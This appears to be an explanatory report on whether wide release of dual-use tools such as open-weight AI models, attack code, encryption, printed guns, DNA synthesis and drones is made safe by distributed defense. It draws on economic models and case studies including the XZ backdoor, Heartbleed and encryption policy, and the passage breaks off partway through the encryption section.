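# How well distributed defense has contained the misuse of widely available dual-use tools

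## What is the case for wide release, and how can history test it?

A dual-use tool serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Encryption can protect a bank transfer or hide a drug deal, and a drone can survey crops or carry a grenade. When such a tool becomes cheap or easy to copy, people disagree about who should have it. Some want a supplier or a government to vet the users. Others favor wide release, which means making the tool available to anyone, in a form that nobody can recall. Their pro-proliferation argument is that wide release is safer than restriction because the many people with honest aims will use the tool to protect themselves and each other against the few who misuse it. This protection is called distributed defense, which many independent parties (users, volunteers, firms, trade bodies) supply without central command.

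In 2026 the argument is mainly about AI. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model should also come with enough information and code for outsiders to study the system, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, whereas an open-weight release can leave the training data secret. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, so customers can reach them only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Closed models are still more capable, but open ones trail by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

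### The advocates

The current dispute began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of copying American models, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

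Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and national leadership, with two paragraphs on security. The signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They argue that closed models don't guarantee safety, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that relying on a handful of closed providers creates single points of failure. Their security case rests on a single precedent, open-source software, which supports most of the internet and, in their view, demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They give no figures on misuse or defense. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

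Three days later the chipmaker Nvidia made a narrower version of the same case when it launched an industry alliance. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the company asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It cites a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where staff used an open model to analyze the attack after closed models refused.

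Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made two different versions of the argument. In July 2024, when Meta released a new generation of its open Llama models, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will check bad actors because they have more computing power, or "compute", and can run more of them. TIME paired this with a reply from Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who said that large actors are not always benevolent and that countries with weak institutions and little money are far more exposed to AI-powered attacks than Silicon Valley is.

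The second version appeared on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which holds that safety comes from a balance of power. Zuckerberg imagines a single person with superhuman hacking skill, who could break into almost any system. If everyone had the same skill, he argues, every system would become more secure than today, because the AI would help to harden and update all of them. This assumes that the owners of all those systems actually do the hardening. The defense he describes is also only partly distributed, because it relies heavily on the state. He says that police and armies have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals, that defenders will have more compute, and that the leading labs should lend the government engineers and early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems first.

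Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology, and the essay calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. Bad actors have had access to harmful compounds for decades, but these have rarely become a serious problem. Zuckerberg suggests this may be because there is less money in them than in cyberattacks. He recommends that labs keep reducing biological risks in their models, governments limit the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, regulators approve new treatments faster, and everyone change course if harmful cases appear. Controlling materials relies on a chokepoint, a step that misusers must pass and that a few suppliers or authorities control.

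Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the most conditional case for wide release. His *d/acc* (2025) centers on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to build technologies that shift the balance toward defense, such as air filtering, quickly made vaccines and provably secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. He warns against spreading technology while ignoring the balance, because where offense has the advantage, decentralization brings a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and then stays in charge for good. In case legal liability rules prove too weak, he also sketches an emergency capability to cut the world's available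 compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Under these versions lie four claims:

1. Defenders outmatch misusers.
2. Many examiners find and fix flaws.
3. Restriction fails anyway.
4. Restriction disarms defenders and concentrates power.

The claim that defenders outmatch misusers combines two ideas, greater numbers and greater resources. Greater numbers alone offer little protection. For example, a farmer who owns a drone does nothing to stop somebody else's drone. The claim would have good support if misuse stayed flat or fell while the tool spread, and a defensive measure plausibly explained why. Evidence against it would include misuse that rose for years alongside adoption, or victims who owned the same tool and got no protection from it.

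The claim about many examiners comes from software, where a vulnerability is a flaw in a program, an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. Zuckerberg says that with open code more people can spot vulnerabilities, harden the system and upgrade to the latest version. This works only if all three steps happen, with outsiders usually finding flaws before attackers use them and users installing patches before attackers turn published flaws into exploits. The claim also applies to less than its advocates tend to allow, because examination helps repair flaws, while a good deal of misuse involves tools that work exactly as their makers intended. Fixing a weak barrel on a printed gun, for example, does not make the gun safer for bystanders.

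Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on the question, sums up the third claim in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Zuckerberg made a version of this claim in 2024, arguing that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their models, so closing them would mainly deprive startups and universities. Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, told TIME that this amounted to conceding the theft and then giving the models away. Past bans would support the claim if determined misusers easily got around them. Restrictions that measurably cut misuse would count against it, even if they stopped only casual or impatient misusers, who may be the majority. Delaying misuse also has value. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which leaves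 time to see a danger coming. Such an interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability is called an adaptation buffer. Even Buterin, who thinks that slowing technology cannot work forever, counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

The last claim is partly about security and partly about politics. The security part is fairly easy to check by looking at whether a rule took the tool away from defenders while attackers kept it, or whether licensed and vetted users went on working much as before. The political part is harder to check. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent mass concentration of power. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes the case on behalf of activists who oppose authoritarian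 governments. Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralization was a bigger worry than any of the specific risks others talk about. Examples of gatekeepers who abused their position would support these arguments. But wide release does not automatically disperse power. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. And because crime figures do not capture surveillance and monopoly, someone could accept that wide release increased misuse and still prefer it. A count of misuse could show how much misuse they were accepting, but it could not refute their position.

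### The case against

Opponents start from a point the letter concedes, that nobody can take back a released tool. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, set out the company's view on its website on July 27, 2026, writing that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open-weight models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. Miotti had made the general point to TIME two years earlier, saying that "offense needs only to get lucky once" while defense has to succeed every time.

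Much of the disagreement over wide release arises because the two sides picture different kinds of defense. Advocates mostly describe best-shot defense, which succeeds if any one participant succeeds, as when a single researcher finds a flaw and the fix then protects everybody. Critics mostly describe weakest-link defense, which is only as good as its worst participant, as when one hospital that never installed the fix lets an attacker into a shared network.

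Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps to predict its position. Their positions are also closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and asks instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The US government has so far leaned toward openness. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the administration's voluntary security reviews would exclude open models. In mid-October the United States still had no blanket ban on Chinese open models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls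 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position, arguing that developers lose control once they publish the weights but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### How to judge a case

Both camps appeal to evidence. Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether a model favors attackers, and the letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Tests before release show what a tool can do. For tools that spread years ago, the historical record also shows how people used them and whether anyone managed to stop the misuse.

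That record needs careful reading, because a list of crimes committed with a tool proves very little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a framework for AI that works equally well for older tools. It centers on marginal risk, which is the additional risk that open models bring compared with closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specify the threat, analyze the existing risk, analyze the existing defenses, present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. It also applies these steps to research on the dangers of open models and finds the evidence lacking in many cases.

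For a tool with a history, the steps reduce to four questions.

Deaths, financial losses and criminal cases are better measures of how much misuse followed a tool's release than predictions or single alarming incidents. These figures can still mislead, because police who start looking for a new kind of weapon will find more such weapons, whether or not the number in circulation has grown.

Marginal harm is the harm a tool adds beyond a baseline of what misusers could already do by other means. Printing a pistol adds almost none if the robber who prints it could have bought one the same afternoon, but it adds a lot if a teenager prints it and had no other way to get a gun.

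Containment means that misuse stayed low, or came back down, relative to what would have happened without the tool or the defense. That alternative cannot be observed, so the best evidence is a change in misuse soon after a particular measure, or a comparison between places that took the measure and similar places that did not. Low misuse alone does not show that a defense worked. The defense may not have been tested, because few people ever wanted to do the harm, as Zuckerberg suspects of chemical and biological weapons.

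Testing distributed defense against history requires identifying who contained the misuse. Volunteers, firms and states all appear in the record, often together. If a police operation or a licensing law brought misuse down, the tool may well have been safe to release, but that success can't be credited to distributed defense, and a future release without police or a law behind it might not have the same result. Firms are harder to classify. Thousands of companies that each secure their own networks are clearly distributed defense, but five suppliers that screen every customer are closer to a chokepoint, even if no government told them to do it.

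### Five tools

Five tools have spread widely enough, and for long enough, to help answer these questions. Strong encryption scrambles messages so that nobody without the key, including the police, can read them. Published attack code and malware kits give anyone a working exploit or ready-made malicious software. People make 3D-printed guns at home, mostly from files they download. Companies sell made-to-order DNA in whatever sequence a customer specifies, subject to any checks they choose to run. Hobbyists, farmers and armies buy small, cheap drones from largely the same sellers.

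The five cases differ in ways that matter to the argument. Encryption and attack code are pure information that can be copied for free, while guns, DNA and drones require materials or machines that someone has to sell. The worst plausible harm ranges from a stolen password to an epidemic. Attack code is the closest case to the precedent in the July letter. Made-to-order DNA is easy to get, but it fits the definition of wide release least well because a supplier can refuse an order, which makes it a useful contrast.

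All five cases are famous because people fought over them, so the sample probably favors tools with visible misuse and leaves out many that spread without trouble. It is also biased in the other direction, because it omits the technologies that officials judged most dangerous, above all nuclear weapons, which governments kept scarce. The five cases therefore cannot yield a success rate for distributed defense, and quoting "three out of five" or "four out of five" as odds for the next tool would misuse them. They can show which defenses worked, against whom, and what those defenses needed in order to work.

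## When should many independent defenders be expected to succeed?

Security is often what economists call a public good, a benefit that everybody in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that they can combine in other ways, and that this changes how much protection a group ends up with. Two of these ways match the weakest-link defense that critics of wide release have in mind and the best-shot defense that advocates describe. If xᵢ is the effort of member i and F is the protection that the whole group gets, the main possibilities are:

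- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to computer security. It illustrates total effort with a city wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined labor. Cornes's *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the extremes of a range, and many real cases lie between them.

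### Finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

Many independent defenders are more likely to succeed when only one of them has to than when all of them do. Suppose 50 people independently examine a program, and each has a 5 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. Now suppose 50 owners run the program on a shared network, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of installing the patch. The chance that all 50 install it is also 0.95⁵⁰, so there is a 92 percent chance that at least one machine stays open to attack. For the whole network to have a 92 percent chance of being safe, each owner would need about a 99.8 percent chance of installing the patch.

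The shared network matters here. If the 50 machines were not connected, an average of 2.5 would still be exposed, but the other owners would not be affected.

Both results also depend on whether the defenders are independent. If all the examiners use the same tool with the same blind spot, 50 of them may do little better than one. Patching, however, works better when every machine relies on the same source. A single automatic update that works 95 percent of the time and reaches every machine keeps the whole network safe 95 percent of the time. Software is therefore safest when many varied examiners look for flaws but one source sends the fix to everyone, so the defense is only partly distributed.

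### Who does the work

The arithmetic takes people's effort for granted. Varian asks how much effort they will choose when each pays for their own. Member i pays cᵢ per unit of effort and gains vᵢ if the system holds, which happens with probability P(F). The member's expected payoff is:

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Members whose effort counts keep adding to it until another unit would cost more than it brings in. They stop where vᵢ × P′(F) = cᵢ, where vᵢ is the member's benefit from success, P′(F) is the extra chance of success per unit of added effort, and cᵢ is the cost of that unit. Under total effort and best shot, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides all the protection, and everyone else free rides, benefiting without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so the member with the lowest ratio sets the level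 for everyone.

For example, suppose the system holds with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each unit of effort helps less than the one before. A unit costs 1, and if the system holds, a bank gains 10 and a small shop gains 2. Under total effort, the bank supplies all the effort and the system holds 90 percent of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, the shop stops when the probability reaches 50 percent, and extra effort by the bank can't raise it. This is the best stable outcome, but both doing nothing is also stable, since neither gains by acting alone. A planner who counted both parties' gains and costs would aim for 92 percent under total effort and 83 percent under the weakest-link rule.

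Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and further short under best shot. The bank and the shop do badly under the weakest-link rule because they are so different. If 50 members all resemble the bank, they can settle on 90 percent under that rule, which is also the ideal, because each knows that doing less would weaken everyone's protection. Under total effort, the same 50 members still reach only 90 percent, since together they do no more than one of them would do alone, while the ideal rises to 99.8 percent. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot.

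That is a problem for the claim that many examiners find and fix flaws. Large numbers help most with best-shot tasks, but people can also most easily justify leaving those tasks to someone else. If only 5 of the 50 examiners look, the chance of finding the flaw drops from 92 to 23 percent.

Members of real groups also differ, as the bank and the shop do. Varian shows that when the cost of taking care varies among members, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is expensive. For weakest-link systems, he proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and anyone who falls short pays for the damage. The defenders still act separately, but they rely on a state to enforce the standard.

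### XZ and Heartbleed

XZ is a compression library that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021, an attacker using the name Jia Tan sent helpful patches, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

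One engineer, Andres Freund, caught the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Linux were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and warned the public on March 29. In the warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher" and that few Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions yet, and those mostly in pre-release form.

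Advocates of openness can fairly count this as a best-shot success, but it was a narrow one. Red Hat's distributions had begun showing memory errors in early March, and Jia Tan had answered with a misleading fix. Reading the public source code would not have helped much either, because Jia Tan had put one part of the backdoor only in the release packages and hidden the rest in test files that reviewers seldom examine. The open project had also given the attacker a way in. Many organizations relied on XZ while one tired volunteer did most of the work on it, much as the free-riding models predict.

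Removing the backdoor took longer than finding it. In August 2025 Binarly, a security company that sells tools for finding such code, reported in *Persistent Risk* (2025) that more than 35 public Docker images (packaged software that others download and build on) still contained the backdoor. The true number was probably higher, because Binarly had checked only a small part of the Docker library. The practical danger was limited, since only someone with the attacker's key could use the backdoor, and only on a reachable machine running the login service.

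Slow fixing did more damage with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library behind much of the web. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years when a Google employee found the flaw in March 2014, and a Finnish security firm found it independently less than two weeks later. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the flaw affected between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular.

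OpenSSL published the flaw and the patch together on April 7. All of the 500 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5 percent were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1 percent in early June, with little progress after the first two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement in the network traffic they examined, but attempts began less than 24 hours after it and came from almost 700 sources. Sites whose keys might have leaked needed new keys as well as the patch, but only 10 percent of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that did, 14 percent kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless.

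The study suggests that bulk patching by large networks and direct warnings to operators can speed up the slowest defenders. More than half of the vulnerable servers sat in ten networks, and when a few of these patched in bulk in late April, the vulnerable share of encrypted servers across the internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in a day. The researchers also warned a random half of the network operators responsible for vulnerable servers. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the warned operators had begun to patch, against 26.8 percent of the others. Most of the world had already heard about Heartbleed by then, so publicity alone had not been enough, and someone had to tell owners which of their machines were vulnerable.

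### When more attempts outweigh better defense

Even a real improvement in defense may not reduce total harm, because releasing a tool also changes how many people attack:

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose misusers make 100 attempts a year, succeed in 10 percent of them and cause $1 million of damage each time, or $10 million a year. After the tool's release, attempts triple to 300 and better defense cuts the success rate to 4 percent. The 12 successes now cause $12 million of damage, 20 percent more than before. Defenders can truthfully report that they stop 96 percent of attacks, up from 90 percent, while critics point out correctly that attacks have tripled. If the loss per success stays the same, release lowers harm only when the success rate falls by a larger factor than attempts rise, which in this example means falling below 3.3 percent.

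The three quantities also affect each other. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender gets better value for effort than the attacker does, so strong defense can reduce attempts as well as successes. But attackers who face many defenders can pick their targets. If release cuts the success rate to 2 percent at well-run firms and leaves it at 10 percent everywhere else, attackers will move to the badly run firms, and the average improvement will overstate the benefit. The loss per success matters most when it is potentially enormous, because one additional epidemic could outweigh a great many prevented burglaries.

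### When publication helps defenders

How much attempts at misuse rise, and how much their success rate falls, depends on who learns what from a release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether publishing dangerous research helps attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while a ready-made exploit also helps people with hardly any skill. This weakens the argument that restriction is futile because a spy agency could build the tool itself, since the agency is only one of many possible misusers. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon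 publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". This is reasonable where a field can agree on norms, but less so where rivals in other countries will publish regardless.

Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, enough people then work on a solution, a good solution is possible, and that solution can spread easily. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own, so keeping them secret protects users less.

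Elsewhere, defenders often lack a practical remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Some viruses are hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no HIV vaccine. A drone can approach an oil facility along many paths, and in 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe knew of no cheap and effective way to stop one. Publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own.

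Shevlane and Dafoe mainly warn against generalizing from software flaws, where the companies behind the July 2026 letter found their precedent. The AI researchers who argued in 2019 for releasing text-generating models borrowed their reasons from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting voices they know. Detectors may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening every call would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication harms security more than it helps. They set aside the benefits of openness for science, growth and accountability, which could still justify publication in those cases.

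### What happens as both sides invest more

Advocates of wide release sometimes accept that attackers gain at first but expect defenders to win in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work out when that is true. In their model of software security, a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the expected number of useful flaws is:

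A × (N − D) / N

If an equally capable attacker and defender each find 10 of a system's 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, that number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find a similar one in ground invasions, where armies leave gaps in the line until they are large enough to fill it.

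The model is too favorable to defenders because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. Attackers kept exploiting Heartbleed after it was publicly disclosed. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the pattern generally arises if a fully covered point is safe, the defender can cover every point, attackers can exploit any gaps in coverage, and overall success depends on success at particular points. A ship under missile attack probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose that each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would produce an average of two hits, and a hundred against a hundred would produce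 an average of twenty. The crew can't keep the number of hits from rising by matching each additional missile with another interceptor, because they can't surround the ship with a solid wall of interceptors. Drones that hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn might eventually form something closer to a wall, although Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

### Predictions for the five tools

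Encryption protects each person who uses it, largely regardless of what others do, and one expert who finds a weakness in a public algorithm can warn everybody. The spread of encryption should therefore have made people much safer from eavesdroppers and thieves. However, a victim's encryption doesn't help expose a criminal who also uses it, so we should expect any containment of criminal use to have come from the police.

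When attack code is published, researchers can be expected to find and fix flaws quickly, and most of the damage should fall on owners who patch late. Attackers who couldn't have written the code themselves should gain the most. Whether quicker patching makes up for their extra attacks has to be measured. Malware outbreaks should end fastest where somebody can repair or protect many machines at once.

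Printed guns make the most difference to people who can follow printing instructions but have no other way to get a weapon, so they should add the most harm in countries where guns are scarce. Other printer owners are likely to contribute almost nothing to containing that harm.

Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link defense whenever a refused customer can try another company. If 50 suppliers each independently refuse a dangerous order 95 percent of the time, a buyer who tries them all will succeed 92 percent of the time. The worst suppliers should therefore matter more than the best, and voluntary screening will probably leave gaps that only a rule for every supplier can close.

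Cheap drones should favor attackers at first. Defenders should catch up only where they can afford to watch nearly every approach, so armies and a few wealthy sites will probably catch up long before ordinary airports and prisons. If defenses that owners bought independently caused a lasting fall in drone misuse at ordinary sites, that would be strong evidence against these models.

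## Did strong encryption protect more people than it helped criminals?

Until the 1990s, governments, armies and banks were the main users of strong encryption, and the United States regulated its export as a weapon. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone encrypt email. Copies soon reached other countries, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996.

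In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while two government agencies each kept half of a spare key that police could obtain with legal authorization. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the police access, and hardly anyone bought the device. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most limits on exporting encryption in commercial and open-source software.

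This history only partly supports the claim that restrictions fail. The export rules didn't keep PGP from anyone determined to have it. But for most of the decade they mainly affected ordinary people who had never thought about encryption, because companies that wanted to sell software abroad had to ship a version with weak encryption.

### What the export rules cost defenders

Web software still supported weak, export-grade encryption after the export rules had ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on this encryption, and Logjam followed in May. The security blogger Bassill described Logjam as doing to Diffie-Hellman, a common method of agreeing on keys, what FREAK had done to RSA, another common method.

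In Diffie-Hellman, a browser and a server use the same large prime p and a second number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then compute the same key, gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper would have to recover a or b to compute it, which takes an impractical amount of computing if p is large enough. The export rules limited p to 512 bits, or about 155 digits.

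By 2015 no modern browser requested the export version. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker between browser and server could still request it by rewriting the browser's opening message. The server then sent a validly signed 512-bit prime. Because the signature didn't cover which version was in use, the browser accepted the weak prime as an ordinary one. Most of the computation needed to break the key depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. This took the researchers a week for each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Among the world's million most popular sites, 8.4 percent of those using encryption were vulnerable, and 92 percent of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes.

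This is direct evidence that restriction can weaken defenders, and that the damage can outlast the restriction by 15 years. The evidence is limited, though, because Adrian and colleagues demonstrated the attack themselves and did not catch criminals using it. The protocol's designers, who left the signature incomplete, and the site owners who never switched off an obsolete option also share the blame. Public scrutiny worked slowly, since the flawed design had been open to inspection since the 1990s. The repair was fast because a few browser makers could reject short primes for all their users, including those who visited badly run sites.

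### How much protection people got

Most people use encryption because someone else turned it on. In 2015, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving websites, for free, the certificates they need for encrypted connections. By its count, the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections worldwide rose from about 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020. In April 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, for its billion users, and almost none of them had to do anything.

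Nobody can count the thefts and blackmail attempts that encryption prevented, because people rarely report eavesdropping that failed. Encryption also doesn't protect someone who types a password into a fake bank site. Its benefit is clearest in cases where it was missing. In 2024 the Chinese-linked group Salt Typhoon broke into large American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, as SecurityWeek reported. The intruders stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of highly targeted people, according to CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024).

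CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote that guidance mainly for senior officials and politicians. Its first recommendation was to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and it named Signal, a free app, as an example. Cooley's *Federal Law Enforcement Recommends Encrypted and Ephemeral Messaging* (2025) recounts that official guidance two weeks earlier had told network engineers to encrypt traffic end to end as far as possible. The US government had complained about encryption for a decade and was now telling its own leaders to depend on it. This advice is better evidence that encryption protects people than any adoption figure, although it concerns people foreign spies want to listen to, and most users face much less capable eavesdroppers.

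### What the police lost

Police use the term "going dark" for cases in which a judge approves a search and officers seize a phone but can't read the evidence on it. In January 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had failed to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, each tied to "a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim", according to the ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*.

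Four months later the FBI admitted that the number was wrong. Its staff had counted phones more than once across three databases, according to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018). The Washington Post put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000, and an internal estimate was near 1,200. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Wray had made the larger number central to the case for special access. Even 1,200 locked phones could hide evidence of terrible crimes, but the bureau had used a count four to eight times too high to argue for changing everyone's security.

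Wiretap records are more useful, because American prosecutors must report every year whether they met encryption and whether they got past it. Before 2012 police had never reported failing to recover the text. They failed four times that year and nine times in 2013, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Criminal Crypto Defeated Cops Nine Times in 2013*. When the number of encrypted wiretaps fell in 2015, Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) concluded that fewer suspects used encryption than people might think. That soon stopped being true. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder found 398 such wiretaps in the 2020 figures, and there were 525 in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. These totals combine state and federal wiretaps:

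| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 41 | 9 | ADMIN Magazine |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 | Engadget |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 | Zuckerman Spaeder |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |

Police encountered encryption in 0.3 percent of authorized wiretaps in 2015 and in at least 30 percent in 2025. The 2025 share is probably higher, because prosecutors had filed no data on 329 of that year's 1,735 orders.

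The FBI argues that even these counts are too low. *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (The Intercept, 2015) reports that Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said agents don't pursue a wiretap when they expect the target to use encryption. The Washington Times (2016) quoted a spokesman as saying that agents "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors". The fall in authorized wiretaps from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025 is consistent with that explanation. However, the courts' office attributes part of the latest drop to other causes, including a backlog that the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared the year before.

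Police also kept making cases. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3 percent more than the year before, even though the number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent. Encryption clearly kept investigators from reading a great deal of evidence. It is much harder to say how many crimes went unsolved as a result, or how many people committed crimes because they felt safe from wiretaps.

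### Child-abuse reports before and after encryption

Strong encryption seems to do the most harm by hiding child sexual abuse. Many platforms detect abuse images by comparing users' files with digital fingerprints of known images, but a company cannot do this with messages it cannot read. American companies must report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police around the world. Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024.

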